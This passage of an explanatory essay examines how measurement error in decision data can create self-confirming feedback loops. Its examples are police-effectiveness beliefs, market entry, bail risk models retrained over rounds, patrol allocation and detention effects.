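The feedback arises because V depends on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks police are effective will hire many where crime is costly and few where it isn't, which makes V large. A leader who thinks police have no effect has no reason to adjust their numbers. If all leaders think so, V is zero, and the data appear to confirm their mistaken belief. This can happen for any nonzero E, however small.

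Suppose the true effect is 2, the cost of crime has a variance of 1, and E is 0.01. In Clyde's model, leaders adjust police numbers in proportion to the effect they believe in. Assume also that each generation of leaders learns only from the previous generation's records. If the first generation believes the effect is 0.01, later generations will believe it is 0.02, 0.08, 0.73, 1.96 and then 1.99, which is almost right. If the first generation believes it is 0.004, later beliefs shrink towards zero. The dividing line is at about 0.005, so with an error this small, leaders fall into the trap only if they start out almost certain that police have no effect.

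Clyde proves a general result that supports this point. If every available action occurs in the data, beliefs come close to the truth as the measure comes close to perfect. The false belief about police depends on nobody trying anything different. In the published version, *Proxy variables and feedback effects in decision making*, Clyde (2025) links this to self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which people's beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about options nobody has tried.

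In a second example, the error persists but stays limited. Firms consider entering markets that range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), but the records give each market's position only roughly. Few firms enter the bad markets, so many of the entries recorded there took place in better ones. Bad markets therefore look more profitable than they are, and too many firms enter them. Their losses then appear in the records and discourage other firms from entering.

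Suppose all positions are equally common, the profit in each market is its position minus 0.5, and the records can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. Firms should enter markets with positions above 0.5, but in Clyde's model they settle on entering those above 0.45. If the records can be off by up to 0.2, they settle on entering those above 0.40. Noisier records always cause more unprofitable entry in this model, but the losses limit how much.

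Clyde's results are theoretical, and the model requires that decision-makers never correct for measurement error. A town whose statistician knew the formula could correct the estimate, provided police numbers varied enough to produce one.

### Whether the loop is infinite

Naggita and Aguma warn of an "infinite inequity loop", but their formulas cover only one round of decisions, so they can't show whether the error lasts or grows. The other studies don't follow a real system through several rounds of retraining either. The bail example can at least show which conditions affect whether the error lasts or grows.

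If the court keeps releasing everyone and nothing else changes, each new model will add the same 6 points for a prior record. The error lasts as long as transport and reminders stay out of the files, but it doesn't grow. Outcome data can correct a wrong prediction without correcting a wrong explanation. If the first model had put the risk for people with a record at 50%, the court would soon see that only 23% missed their hearings. The next model's estimate would be much closer, but it would still attribute the 6 points to the record.

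The error grows only if outcomes change the inputs. Suppose the same 1,000 people return to court repeatedly, and anyone who misses a hearing has a record from then on. People without transport acquire records faster, so having a record becomes a better sign of lacking transport. The difference in predicted risk rises from 6.1 points to 7.1 in the second round and 7.9 in the third. It peaks at about 10.5 points and then falls back towards 10, because by then nearly everyone has a record and the few who don't nearly all have transport. If missed hearings stopped counting after a few years, the growth would end sooner.

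The patrol model behaves differently because the department looks for crime where it has already found it. A small difference between areas grows until one area gets almost every patrol, though independent reports from residents stop this growth much earlier.

Detention could also make a wrong explanation come true. Of the 450 defendants with a record, 150 have transport and reminders. Suppose the court detains all 450, and a third of these 150 lose their jobs, and with them their cars and phones. When the court next releases the whole group, 25.6% will miss their hearings instead of 23.3%. The next model will accurately rate people with a record as riskier. This is closer to the growing inequity Naggita and Aguma fear than a growing statistical error would be, because more people now face obstacles to attending. A court could detect this effect only by comparing what happens to people it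 detained with what happens to similar people it released.
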